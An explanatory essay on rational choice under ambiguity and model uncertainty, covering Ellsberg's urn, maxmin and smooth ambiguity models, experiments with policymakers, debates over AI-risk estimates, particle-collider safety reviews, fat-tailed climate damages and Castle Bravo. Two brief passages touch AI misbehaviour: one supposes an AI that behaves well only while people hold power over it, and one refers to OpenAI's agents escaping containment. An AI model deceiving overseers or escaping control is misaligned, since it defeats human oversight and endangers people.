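With Mira and Jonas's stakes, a person who estimates the risk at 50% can refuse to launch today without waiting for better evidence. At that risk, launching today is worth 1 − 6 × 0.5 = −2, while never launching is worth 0. Better evidence might eventually justify a launch.

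At a 10% risk, the same pessimism about evidence points the other way. Let e be the chance that the study gives Jonas his answer within the year. If it doesn't, he launches anyway, having paid for the delay. Waiting is then worth

e × 0.8 + (1 − e) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.5e,

which is more than 0.4 only if e is above 20%. If Irving convinced Jonas that the answer almost certainly wouldn't come in time, but left his estimate at 10%, Jonas would lose his reason to wait. He would need some other reason, such as a belief that researchers could use the year to make the technology safer.

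A one-in-five chance is a modest requirement for a study, but some dangers would be very hard to study in advance, such as an AI system that behaved well only while people had power over it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, ten years without a disaster lower the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10% to 4%, because a dangerous technology could have caused a disaster at any time. If it could do so only above a level of capability that nobody had reached, the chance would still be 10% after those ten years.

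## Is it rational to avoid a risk because its probability is poorly known?

Sometimes people have to act before they can get good evidence, using a probability they don't trust. Suppose Mira and Jonas are advising a government about a new technology. Their best guess is that the risk of disaster is 10%, but both admit that any estimate from 2% to 30% would be reasonable. Jonas wants the government to act on the best guess, since it already reflects everything he and Mira know. Mira wants the government to be more cautious than it would be if the risk were known to be 10%, like the chance of rolling a one on a fair ten-sided die.

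Economists call this situation ambiguity because nobody knows the probabilities with confidence. Mira shows ambiguity aversion rather than risk aversion, since a known 10% risk would worry her less.

### Ellsberg's urn

The modern debate began with a puzzle in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that the players don't know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible bets:

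| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between betting on red and black, and then between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. Very often they chose red and then black-or-yellow, the bet with the known chance in each pair. Exactly 30 balls win for red, while anywhere from none to 60 could win for black. In the second pair, exactly 60 balls win for black-or-yellow, while anywhere from 30 to 90 could win for red-or-yellow.

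No set of probabilities fits both choices. An expected-utility maximiser prefers red to black only if

P(red) > P(black),

and prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow only if

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Taking P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first condition. It makes no difference how much the person values $100.

The two choices together violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under it, if two options have the same result in some case, that result should not affect the choice between them. The red and black bets both pay nothing on yellow, and the other two bets both pay $100 on yellow, so the payoff on yellow should not affect either choice.

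Ellsberg put his questions to economists and statisticians informally, not in a controlled experiment. Some of them, including Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms or said they would. Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Ellsberg reports that others, including Savage, broke them and kept their choices after thinking it over. Savage is very unlikely to have misunderstood his own axiom, though his decision doesn't prove that the choices are rational.

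People can sometimes remove the ambiguity themselves. If they toss a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow, they have a one in three chance of winning whatever the proportion of black to yellow, the same as if they bet on red. Ellsberg's subjects could not do this, because he chose the colours. Mira and Jonas can't do it either, because the government can't toss a coin to decide whether to bet for or against a disaster.

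### Five ways to use the same range

Suppose Mira and Jonas agree that holding back has a utility of 0, success has a utility of 15 and disaster has a utility of −85. If the risk is p, going ahead is worth

(1 − p) × 15 − p × 85 = 15 − 100p,

so the break-even probability is 15%. Going ahead is worth 13 if the risk is 2%, 5 if it is 10%, and −15 if it is 30%. Jonas uses the best guess and advises the government to go ahead.

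Mira uses a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. It requires a set C of probabilities that the person considers reasonable. Mira works out an option's expected utility (EU) for every probability in the set, and judges the option by the lowest:

value = the minimum of EU(p), for p in C.

Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility because it selects the option with the highest minimum. Going ahead has a minimum of −15, so Mira advises the government to hold back.

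The same rule produces the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn. In the worst case, a bet on red has a one in three chance of winning and a bet on black has none. A bet on black-or-yellow has a two in three chance, and a bet on red-or-yellow has one in three in the worst case. Mira is comparing worst-case chances of winning rather than worst outcomes, which are $0 for all four bets.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. Under the most distinctive one, which concerns hedging, someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose between a bet on black and a bet on yellow removes the ambiguity of both. Anyone who obeys this axiom and several other, more ordinary axioms chooses as if using maxmin with some set of probabilities.

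Critics often find maxmin too gloomy. A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz also counts the best case, using a weight h for pessimism:

value = h × lowest EU + (1 − h) × highest EU.

If h is a half, going ahead is worth 0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × 13 = −1, so the government should hold back. It should go ahead if h is below about 46%. With Ellsberg's urn, anyone whose h is above a half makes the usual choices, while those with a lower h prefer the unknown chances, as a minority of people do.

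Both rules ignore the best guess. Ellsberg thought this wasted evidence, and proposed a mixture of the best guess and the worst case:

value = ρ × EU at the best guess + (1 − ρ) × lowest EU.

Here ρ is the person's confidence in the best guess. In this example the government should go ahead if ρ is above 75%.

The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, developed, uses the whole range. A person gives each possible level of risk a weight μ, according to how likely they think it is to be the true one. They then pass each expected utility through a function φ before averaging:

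value = the sum of μ(p) × φ(EU(p)).

If φ is a straight line, this ranks options in the same order as expected utility. If φ bends downwards, a bad expected utility counts for more than an equally large good one. For someone whose aversion to ambiguity is constant, φ(x) = −e^(−ax)/a, where a larger a means stronger aversion.

Suppose the weights are 50% on a risk of 2%, 30% on 10% and 20% on 30%, which average to 10%. If a is 0.05, going ahead is as good as a sure gain of 1.7, so the government should go ahead. If a is 0.1, going ahead is as bad as a sure loss of 1.9. As a grows without limit, the value of going ahead approaches −15, its value under the maxmin rule.

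One advantage of this model is that it separates how uncertain people are from how much they dislike uncertainty. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that maxmin usually combines the two. If someone else used maxmin with a range of 2% to 50%, we could not tell whether they knew less than Mira or were more cautious.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single model that may be slightly wrong. Their robust approach looks for the most damaging alternative, but gives each alternative a bonus that grows with its distance from the original:

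value = the minimum of [EU(p) + θ × distance from the original model].

The bonus keeps far-fetched alternatives from dominating the decision, and a smaller θ means less trust in the original estimate. Suppose that estimate is 10% and θ is 100. If we measure distance by relative entropy, as Hansen and Sargent do, the total is lowest at a risk of about 23%. Going ahead is then worth −8.2 + 7.3, or about −0.9, so the government should hold back. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) combines this worry about a faulty model with ambiguity about which model to use.

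| Rule | Value of going ahead | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | Go ahead |
| Maxmin | −15 | Hold back |
| Hurwicz, h = 50% | −1 | Hold back |
| Ellsberg, ρ = 80% | 1 | Go ahead |
| Smooth, a = 0.05 | 1.7 | Go ahead |
| Smooth, a = 0.1 | −1.9 | Hold back |
| Robust, θ = 100 | −0.9 | Hold back |

Everyone in this table has the same best guess and the same utilities.

### What if holding back is ambiguous too?

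The consequences of holding back are rarely certain, though Mira and Jonas have treated them that way so far. Suppose the technology would protect people from a new disease, and an outbreak without it would cause a loss of 100. Their best guess for the chance of an outbreak is 3%, but anything from 0% to 20% would be reasonable.

| | At the best guess | In the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 5 | −15 |
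| Hold back | −3 | −20 |

Jonas still wants to go ahead, and Mira now does too, because holding back has the worse worst case. She is no less averse to ambiguity, and the technology is as dangerous as before.

The two advisers can swap recommendations. Suppose holding back would also give engineers time to find a safer technology, which raises its value at the best guess from −3 to 7 but leaves its worst-case value unchanged. Jonas should then advise the government to hold back, and Mira should advise it to go ahead.

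Ellsberg saw that rules like his tend to favour whatever people are already doing, because the odds of a familiar course seem better known than those of a new one. He warned that confidence in the familiar course may come from overlooking some of its dangers. If Mira had never thought about the disease, she would have recommended holding back and believed she was being careful.

Ambiguity aversion usually supports stronger climate policy. In several economic models, the best environmental policy is stricter for people who dislike ambiguity, because scientists are unsure how much damage further emissions would do. In arguments about pausing AI development, each side can point to ambiguity in the other's plan. Nobody knows the odds that people could control a superintelligent system or that a pause would hold, or who would take the lead if it didn't. Two people who dislike ambiguity equally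 could therefore want opposite policies.

### How people choose

Ambiguity aversion is common but far from universal. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) tested 80 people from 49 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Forty-three were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or universities. Participants chose whether to bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. They could choose the colour, and a correct bet was worth €50, but only one person in 50 would play for real money. Berger and Bosetti also tested 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan, for smaller prizes.

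| Preference | Policymakers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Known urn | 57.5% | 70.4% |
| Neither | 27.5% | 20.6% |
| Unknown urn | 15% | 9% |

Since people could choose their colour, they had little reason to fear that somebody had rigged the unknown urn against them.

Some economists suspect that people who avoid the unknown urn are just bad at combining probabilities. Berger and Bosetti tested this with a third urn, whose balls would be all red or all black depending on the toss of a fair coin. A bet on it has a 50% chance of winning, and 41 of the 80 policymakers correctly treated it as equivalent to the known urn. But 22 of those 41 still preferred the known urn to the unknown one, so difficulty combining probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

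A fourth urn was closer to the problem of AI risk because two experts with excellent records disagreed about it. One thought all the balls were red, and the other thought they were all black. Of the 80 policymakers, 41 preferred the known urn, 23 had no preference and 16 preferred the experts' urn. Of the 41 who avoided the experts' urn, 34 also avoided the unknown urn, so people who dislike conflicting advice tend to dislike missing information too.

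These choices show which urn people preferred, but not how much they would give up for it. Ellsberg found that many people still preferred the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls were the winning colour, though they switched when the odds were bad enough. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for this switching point in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* They concluded that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary influence, and that people mostly behaved as if the unknown colours were equally likely. Someone with such a mild aversion would probably side with Jonas.

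The climate experiment also involved only prizes, and people often treat losses differently. In *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018), Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 people with gains and losses at different levels of probability. They found the usual ambiguity aversion when people had a moderate chance of winning something, but this aversion tended to disappear or reverse when winning was unlikely or when people stood to lose money.

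One explanation is that people treat a vague probability as closer to fifty-fifty than a known one. A bet with an unknown chance of winning might seem more attractive than one with a known 10% chance, because the unknown chance could be much higher. The same tendency makes an unlikely loss more frightening when its probability is unknown, but a likely loss less frightening, because its probability could be lower.

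On this explanation, most people would find Mira and Jonas's vague 10% risk of disaster worse than a known 10% risk. People who already think disaster is likely might prefer a plan with unknown odds to one that will probably fail. But the experiments used small sums of money, so they are weak evidence of how people would choose when everyone's life is at stake.

### Changing plans and refusing information

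Many people make Ellsberg's choices, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that this is a mistake. They argue this because the choices lead to strange behaviour when people can learn something along the way, even though they look reasonable when made only once.

Suppose Mira applies maxmin to Ellsberg's urn, so she prefers betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. Somebody has drawn the ball and offers to tell her whether it is yellow. If it is, she will win $100. If it isn't, she can bet on red or black. She plans to bet on black, which would give her the same prospects as the black-or-yellow bet.

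She then hears that the ball is not yellow. There are 30 red balls and between 0 and 60 black ones, so the chance of red is now at least one in three, while the chance of black could be zero. Under the maxmin rule, she should bet on red. She had planned for this news, but by switching to red she abandons her plan and ends up with the same prospects as a bet on red-or-yellow.

This can cost her money. Suppose she can have the red-or-yellow bet free, or pay $1 to learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, choose red or black. She pays because she plans to choose black. But if she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she switches to red, so she has paid $1 for the bet she could have had free.

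If Mira foresees this, she will prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow. If she values every dollar equally, the maxmin rule makes black-or-yellow worth about $67 to her and red-or-yellow about $33, so she should pay up to about $33 to stay ignorant. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid information like this. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Mira should be embarrassed, as should a statistician who refused to look at free data.

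Mira could avoid both problems by sticking to her original plan. One published version of the theory lets her do this by discarding the probabilities that would make her switch. But her choice can then depend on money she has already spent. Suppose that, before betting on red or black, she can pay $30 to add a $100 prize for yellow. She should pay, and bet on black if the ball isn't yellow. If the prize costs $35, she shouldn't buy it, and should bet on red. In both cases she knows the same things about the ball and faces the same choice between red and black, and the only difference is a payment she can't get back.

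Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), defends people who refuse the information. He agrees that it is irrational to pay a dollar for nothing, but argues that a person who foresees the switch has a good reason not to listen. Mira would be happy to hear whether the ball was yellow if she could commit to betting on black. She wants to avoid the chance to change her mind, which in this case comes with the information.

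Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with people who throw away their cigarettes. They argue that smokers can't reason away their cravings, but Mira can change the rule she uses to make decisions. Their argument is strong when applied to one person with time to reflect, but weaker when applied to a government, because today's ministers can't control how their successors will think and may want to bind them.

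Siniscalchi points out that no theory can have all three of these attractive features: allowing every kind of ambiguity aversion, requiring people to carry out their plans, and requiring them to ignore possibilities that are no longer open. Expected utility has the last two but rules out ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi thinks his critics are expressing their own taste about which feature to give up.

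Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the criticism misdescribes what people plan for. It assumes that Mira expects to learn only whether the ball is yellow. But she might think she could also learn its exact colour, or learn nothing. If she would bet on black after some reports and red after others, her original preference agrees with at least one of her later ones, so she isn't clearly inconsistent. On Hill's account, people turn down information only if accepting it would mean losing other information they expected to receive.

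If Mira is sure that she will hear only about yellow, Hill's theory implies that her beliefs must take a form that doesn't produce Ellsberg's choices. So he defends ambiguity aversion against the charge of inconsistency partly by ruling it out in the example that seemed to show the inconsistency. His defense may work better outside the laboratory, where governments seldom know exactly what they will learn or when.

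Other defenders question whether expected utility should be the standard. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories for beliefs that no single set of probabilities can express. Supporters of these theories argue that Mira can calculate perfectly well but lacks some of the information that expected utility requires.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two senses in which a choice can be rational. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's at every reasonable probability. It is subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across those probabilities is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. The paper's idea is that a person can convince others that an objectively rational choice is right, and that nobody can convince that person that a subjectively rational choice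 is wrong.

In the original example, neither going ahead nor holding back is objectively rational. Going ahead is better if the risk is 2%, and holding back is better if it is 30%. Mira's refusal is subjectively rational, but she has no argument that Jonas must accept. Ambiguity aversion therefore seems permissible in a single decision, but not required. It is harder to defend in a long series of decisions, where Mira has to explain in advance how she will respond to news.

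### Are estimates of AI risk too unreliable to use?

Some people think estimates of AI risk are too poor for governments to use at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to use a well-tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The remaining method is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

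In a forecasting tournament from late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These differences remained after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

A good track record wouldn't show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

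In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's host is too quick to dismiss all this as a misunderstanding of how subjective probability works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if companies or private individuals use those probabilities. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify to the people affected.

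A reader of the essay raised a better objection. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so it needs the kind of support they say other forecasts lack.

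They could answer that governments need a better justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. But people who fear AI think companies are already endangering everyone without their consent. Any rule about which side has to prove its case comes from a view about fairness or freedom, and doesn't follow from the probabilities being unreliable.

An unreliable estimate can still be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a government accepts the experts' middle range of 0.25% to 12%, with 3% as its best guess. Its break-even probability determines whether the ambiguity matters:

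| Break-even probability | Jonas's advice | Mira's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 5% | Go ahead | Hold back |
| 0.1% | Hold back | Hold back |

The whole range lies below 15% and above 0.1%, so in those cases nobody needs to know which expert is right. Ambiguity aversion affects only the middle case. If the government also took seriously the lowest superforecaster estimates, which were close to zero, the last case would become uncertain as well, though Mira and Jonas would still give the same advice.

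Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not trust the range either, since all the experts could share the same bias. But suppose Mira gives up on the range and treats any risk from 0% to 100% as reasonable, both for going ahead and for holding back. If the possible disasters are equally bad, both options have the same worst case, so maxmin doesn't favor either. To recommend anything, including leaving AI companies alone, she has to treat some probabilities as more reasonable than others.

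Evidence can help narrow a range of estimates without producing a trustworthy point estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. Nobody can calculate the frequency of extinction from the escape of OpenAI's agents two years later, but anyone who had assumed that developers would easily keep such systems contained now has good reason to reject their own lowest estimates.

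## What if the calculation is wrong or leaves a danger out?

Mira and Jonas's range of 2% to 30% covers the doubts they know they have, but not a mistake in the calculation that nobody has noticed or a danger that nobody has thought of. Two people can accept the same calculated risk and still choose differently because one thinks such a mistake is much more likely than the other does.

### When the argument may be flawed

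Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The overall risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

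In their example the argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. Even if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The total is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would be practically the same.

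Suppose Jonas accepts these figures, but Mira thinks the chance of a flaw is one in a hundred and the risk if there is one is also one in a hundred. Her total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times Jonas's, even though they have read the same report and neither has found anything wrong with it.

Doubt about the theory or calculation behind an estimate is often called model uncertainty. Ord and his co-authors prefer to distinguish three parts of an argument that can fail: the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. A calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

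Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how common serious flaws are in published papers. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one and ten in 1,000 if readers checked every journal as closely as the leading ones. To estimate how often people make simple arithmetic errors, they looked at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time even though lives depend on it. They guessed that people who assess risks make about one mistake in every 1,000 simple calculations.

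These comparisons are loose, because biomedical papers may go wrong more often than physics papers, and many errors don't affect a paper's conclusion. The formula allows for harmless errors, since an activity can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed. But nobody has good data on how often such an activity is dangerous, and the total depends on that figure as much as on the chance of a flaw.

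Doubt about the report's argument is more likely to raise the risk estimate than lower it, because the report's figure is one in a billion and nearly any other figure would be higher. Ord and colleagues also allow for error in their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

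### The safety of particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared it would make a strangelet. This hypothetical lump of matter might convert the nuclei around it into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

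From this evidence, one group calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth during its planned ten-year run was below one in 50 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 bystanders, so the bound alone should not reassure anyone. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel of physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the two numbers. Even when he and Kent started from the same bound, they disagreed about what it meant for safety.

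The group had also said it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million times the planned ten years, so the upper limit on the risk would rise to about 100% and would no longer rule out any level of risk.

Another group argued from the survival of the Moon that the risk was at most about one in 10,000, and originally said that this limit left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it. A later, tighter limit of one in 100,000 still allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. The group still thought the theoretical arguments were enough to rule out a disaster.

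For comparison, Kent looked at British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the annual risk of killing about five people at one in a million. An equally strict limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. He suggested the limit might be nearer 10⁻²² if the government also valued future generations.

Kent was careful to present the figure of 120 deaths as an upper limit rather than a prediction, since the evidence was consistent with a risk of zero. He asked whether people would go ahead if the risk were at its upper limit, which resembles the maxmin rule for a range of probabilities. Someone who relied on a best guess instead could accept all of Kent's arithmetic and still run the collider.

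The calculations could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in one of the strangelet arguments. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if natural collisions destroyed most planets, only people on the surviving ones would be around to look at the evidence. The argument's conclusion still held after Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the earlier limit.

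The theory behind another reassurance changed. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek assumed that the accelerators of the time could not make black holes. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), later advances in string theory undermined his reasons. By the time CERN was preparing to open the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), black holes had become the main worry.

At CERN's request, five physicists reviewed the danger in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), again starting from cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least as much energy as an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.

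The comparison has a gap. New particles from cosmic rays would usually be moving fast, and might pass through the Earth, while those from the LHC would tend to be slow and could stay. The review answered this in stages:

1. Any tiny black hole should evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation. Physicists broadly agree that this radiation exists, although nobody has directly observed it.
2. If black holes didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays produced, with no visible harm.
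3. If they somehow stayed neutral, very dense stars would still have stopped them. Black holes that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars, but the stars are still there.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach because each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. If three independent arguments each have a one in a hundred chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Arguments that rely on the same physics are not fully independent, so the chance would be higher.

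Ord and colleagues still thought the review should not settle the question. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With a population of 6.5 billion, the total risk would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the review were one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They saw no good argument for such a low figure, but they had no evidence for a higher one either. Someone who finds the survival of dense stars convincing regardless of the theory could reasonably put that risk far below 0.15%.

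Physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the review, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. By Ord's formula, such a figure does little to establish the actual risk, because the chance of a flaw in the reasoning is so much larger. The colliders have since run for years without a disaster, but nearly everyone expected that, so it can't show whether the risk was 10⁻⁴⁰ or one in a million.

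A better way to build confidence is to pay people to find mistakes. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent wanted one team to make the case for safety and another to attack it. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with the teams criticising each other over several rounds. If Mira and Jonas disagree about the chance of a flaw, a serious attempt to find one should bring their estimates closer together.

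### When the extremes outweigh the central estimate

People can also agree about the most likely outcome and about a 10% risk of something worse, but disagree about how much worse it could be. Suppose Mira and Jonas both expect about 3°C of global warming and see a 10% chance of more than 5°C. Jonas's probabilities follow a bell curve, while Mira's fall more slowly, to an eighth each time the temperature doubles.

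| Chance of warming above | Jonas | Mira |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10% | 10% |
| 7°C | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| 10°C | 0.0004% | 1.25% |

Mira's distribution has what economists call a fat or thick tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely but not nearly as unlikely as on a bell curve. Suppose the damage also rises eightfold each time the temperature doubles, starting from 10 at 5°C. Mira's expected loss then includes at least these amounts:

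| Warming | Probability | Smallest loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10°C | 8.75% | 10 | 0.875 |
| 10–20°C | 1.09% | 80 | 0.875 |
| 20–40°C | 0.137% | 640 | 0.875 |

Every further row would add another 0.875, so the expected loss has no upper limit. Nobody expects 40°C of warming, but the table shows how very unlikely outcomes can add more to the expected loss than all the others combined.

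Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate policy faces this sort of problem. His "dismal theorem" is about people's consumption rather than the temperature. The value of a little extra consumption is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is a person's consumption and γ is their risk aversion, so it rises without limit as C approaches zero. To decide how much people should give up now to protect the future, economists average that value over all possible futures, and the average is infinite if the tails are thick enough.

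The thick tails come from not knowing how widely outcomes can vary. Each possible spread might give a bell curve, but an average of wide and narrow curves has thicker tails than a single bell curve. More evidence makes the very wide curves less likely without ruling them out. Weitzman concluded that these tails can matter more than the discount rate, which economists had argued about for years.

In practice no loss is infinite, so an analyst can set a limit on how bad things could get. The expected loss then depends heavily on that limit. In the table, stopping at 10°C gives an expected loss of at least 0.875 from these extremes, and stopping at 40°C triples that minimum. Mira and Jonas could agree about the whole table and still recommend different policies because they stopped at different rows.

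Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. In the example, the total would be finite if damage rose only fourfold with each doubling of temperature, because each row would then add half as much as the one before. Nordhaus agreed that where the conditions hold, economists can't use standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis.

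Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. It seems sensible to defend the argument on the basis of those ideas. Even if the expected loss is finite, a government should find out how likely the worst outcomes are and should not base its whole policy on the most likely outcome.

The philosopher Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. If he is right, a better climate model might not settle their dispute.

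Infinite losses would also be a problem for Weitzman's side. Someone could imagine a tiny chance that very rapid emissions cuts would lead to economic collapse and war. If that tail were also thick enough, both policies would have infinite expected losses, and expected utility could not rank them.

### A reaction left out of the model

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a nuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Scientists had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it reached 15. Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, which is still far below the actual yield.

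About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which the designers were relying on, and most of the rest was lithium-7, whose contribution they had neglected. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains that neutrons in the explosion turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses. The bomb therefore had much more fuel than its designers thought.

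Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles. It exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation, according to *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). It also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The designers were experts working on something they knew was dangerous. Giving a range instead of a point estimate did not protect them, because the model behind it left out the reaction. They could have varied every number in that model and still not predicted 15 megatons.

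We can't tell from one famous failure how common such failures are. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and Kunkle and Ristvet call Castle Bravo the only American test that promptly harmed civilian populations. Still, even one such surprise in 67 tests would be a far higher rate than one in a billion.

### Leaving room for "something else"

Castle Bravo is an example of an unknown unknown, a possible outcome missing from the list. One way to allow for such outcomes is to add a category called "something else" and give it a probability. Philosophers call this category a catch-all.

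Suppose Mira is assessing a new chemical plant and has not included a catch-all for dangers she hasn't thought of. She gives the plant a 90% chance of being safe, a 6% chance of exploding and a 4% chance of leaking. An engineer then points out that it could also poison the groundwater, which she had not considered. Her probabilities already add up to 100%, so she has to lower at least one of them to give the new danger any probability.

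Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for doing this. If A and B are old possibilities that can't both happen, their relative probabilities should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P⁺ is the probability after the person becomes aware of the new possibility. If Mira gives poisoning a 10% chance, she should multiply each of the old figures by 0.9:

| | Before | After |
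|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 81% |
| Explosion | 6% | 5.4% |
| Leak | 4% | 3.6% |
| Poisoned groundwater | Not considered | 10% |

An explosion is still one and a half times as likely as a leak, but the total risk has risen from 10% to 19%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new danger should get.

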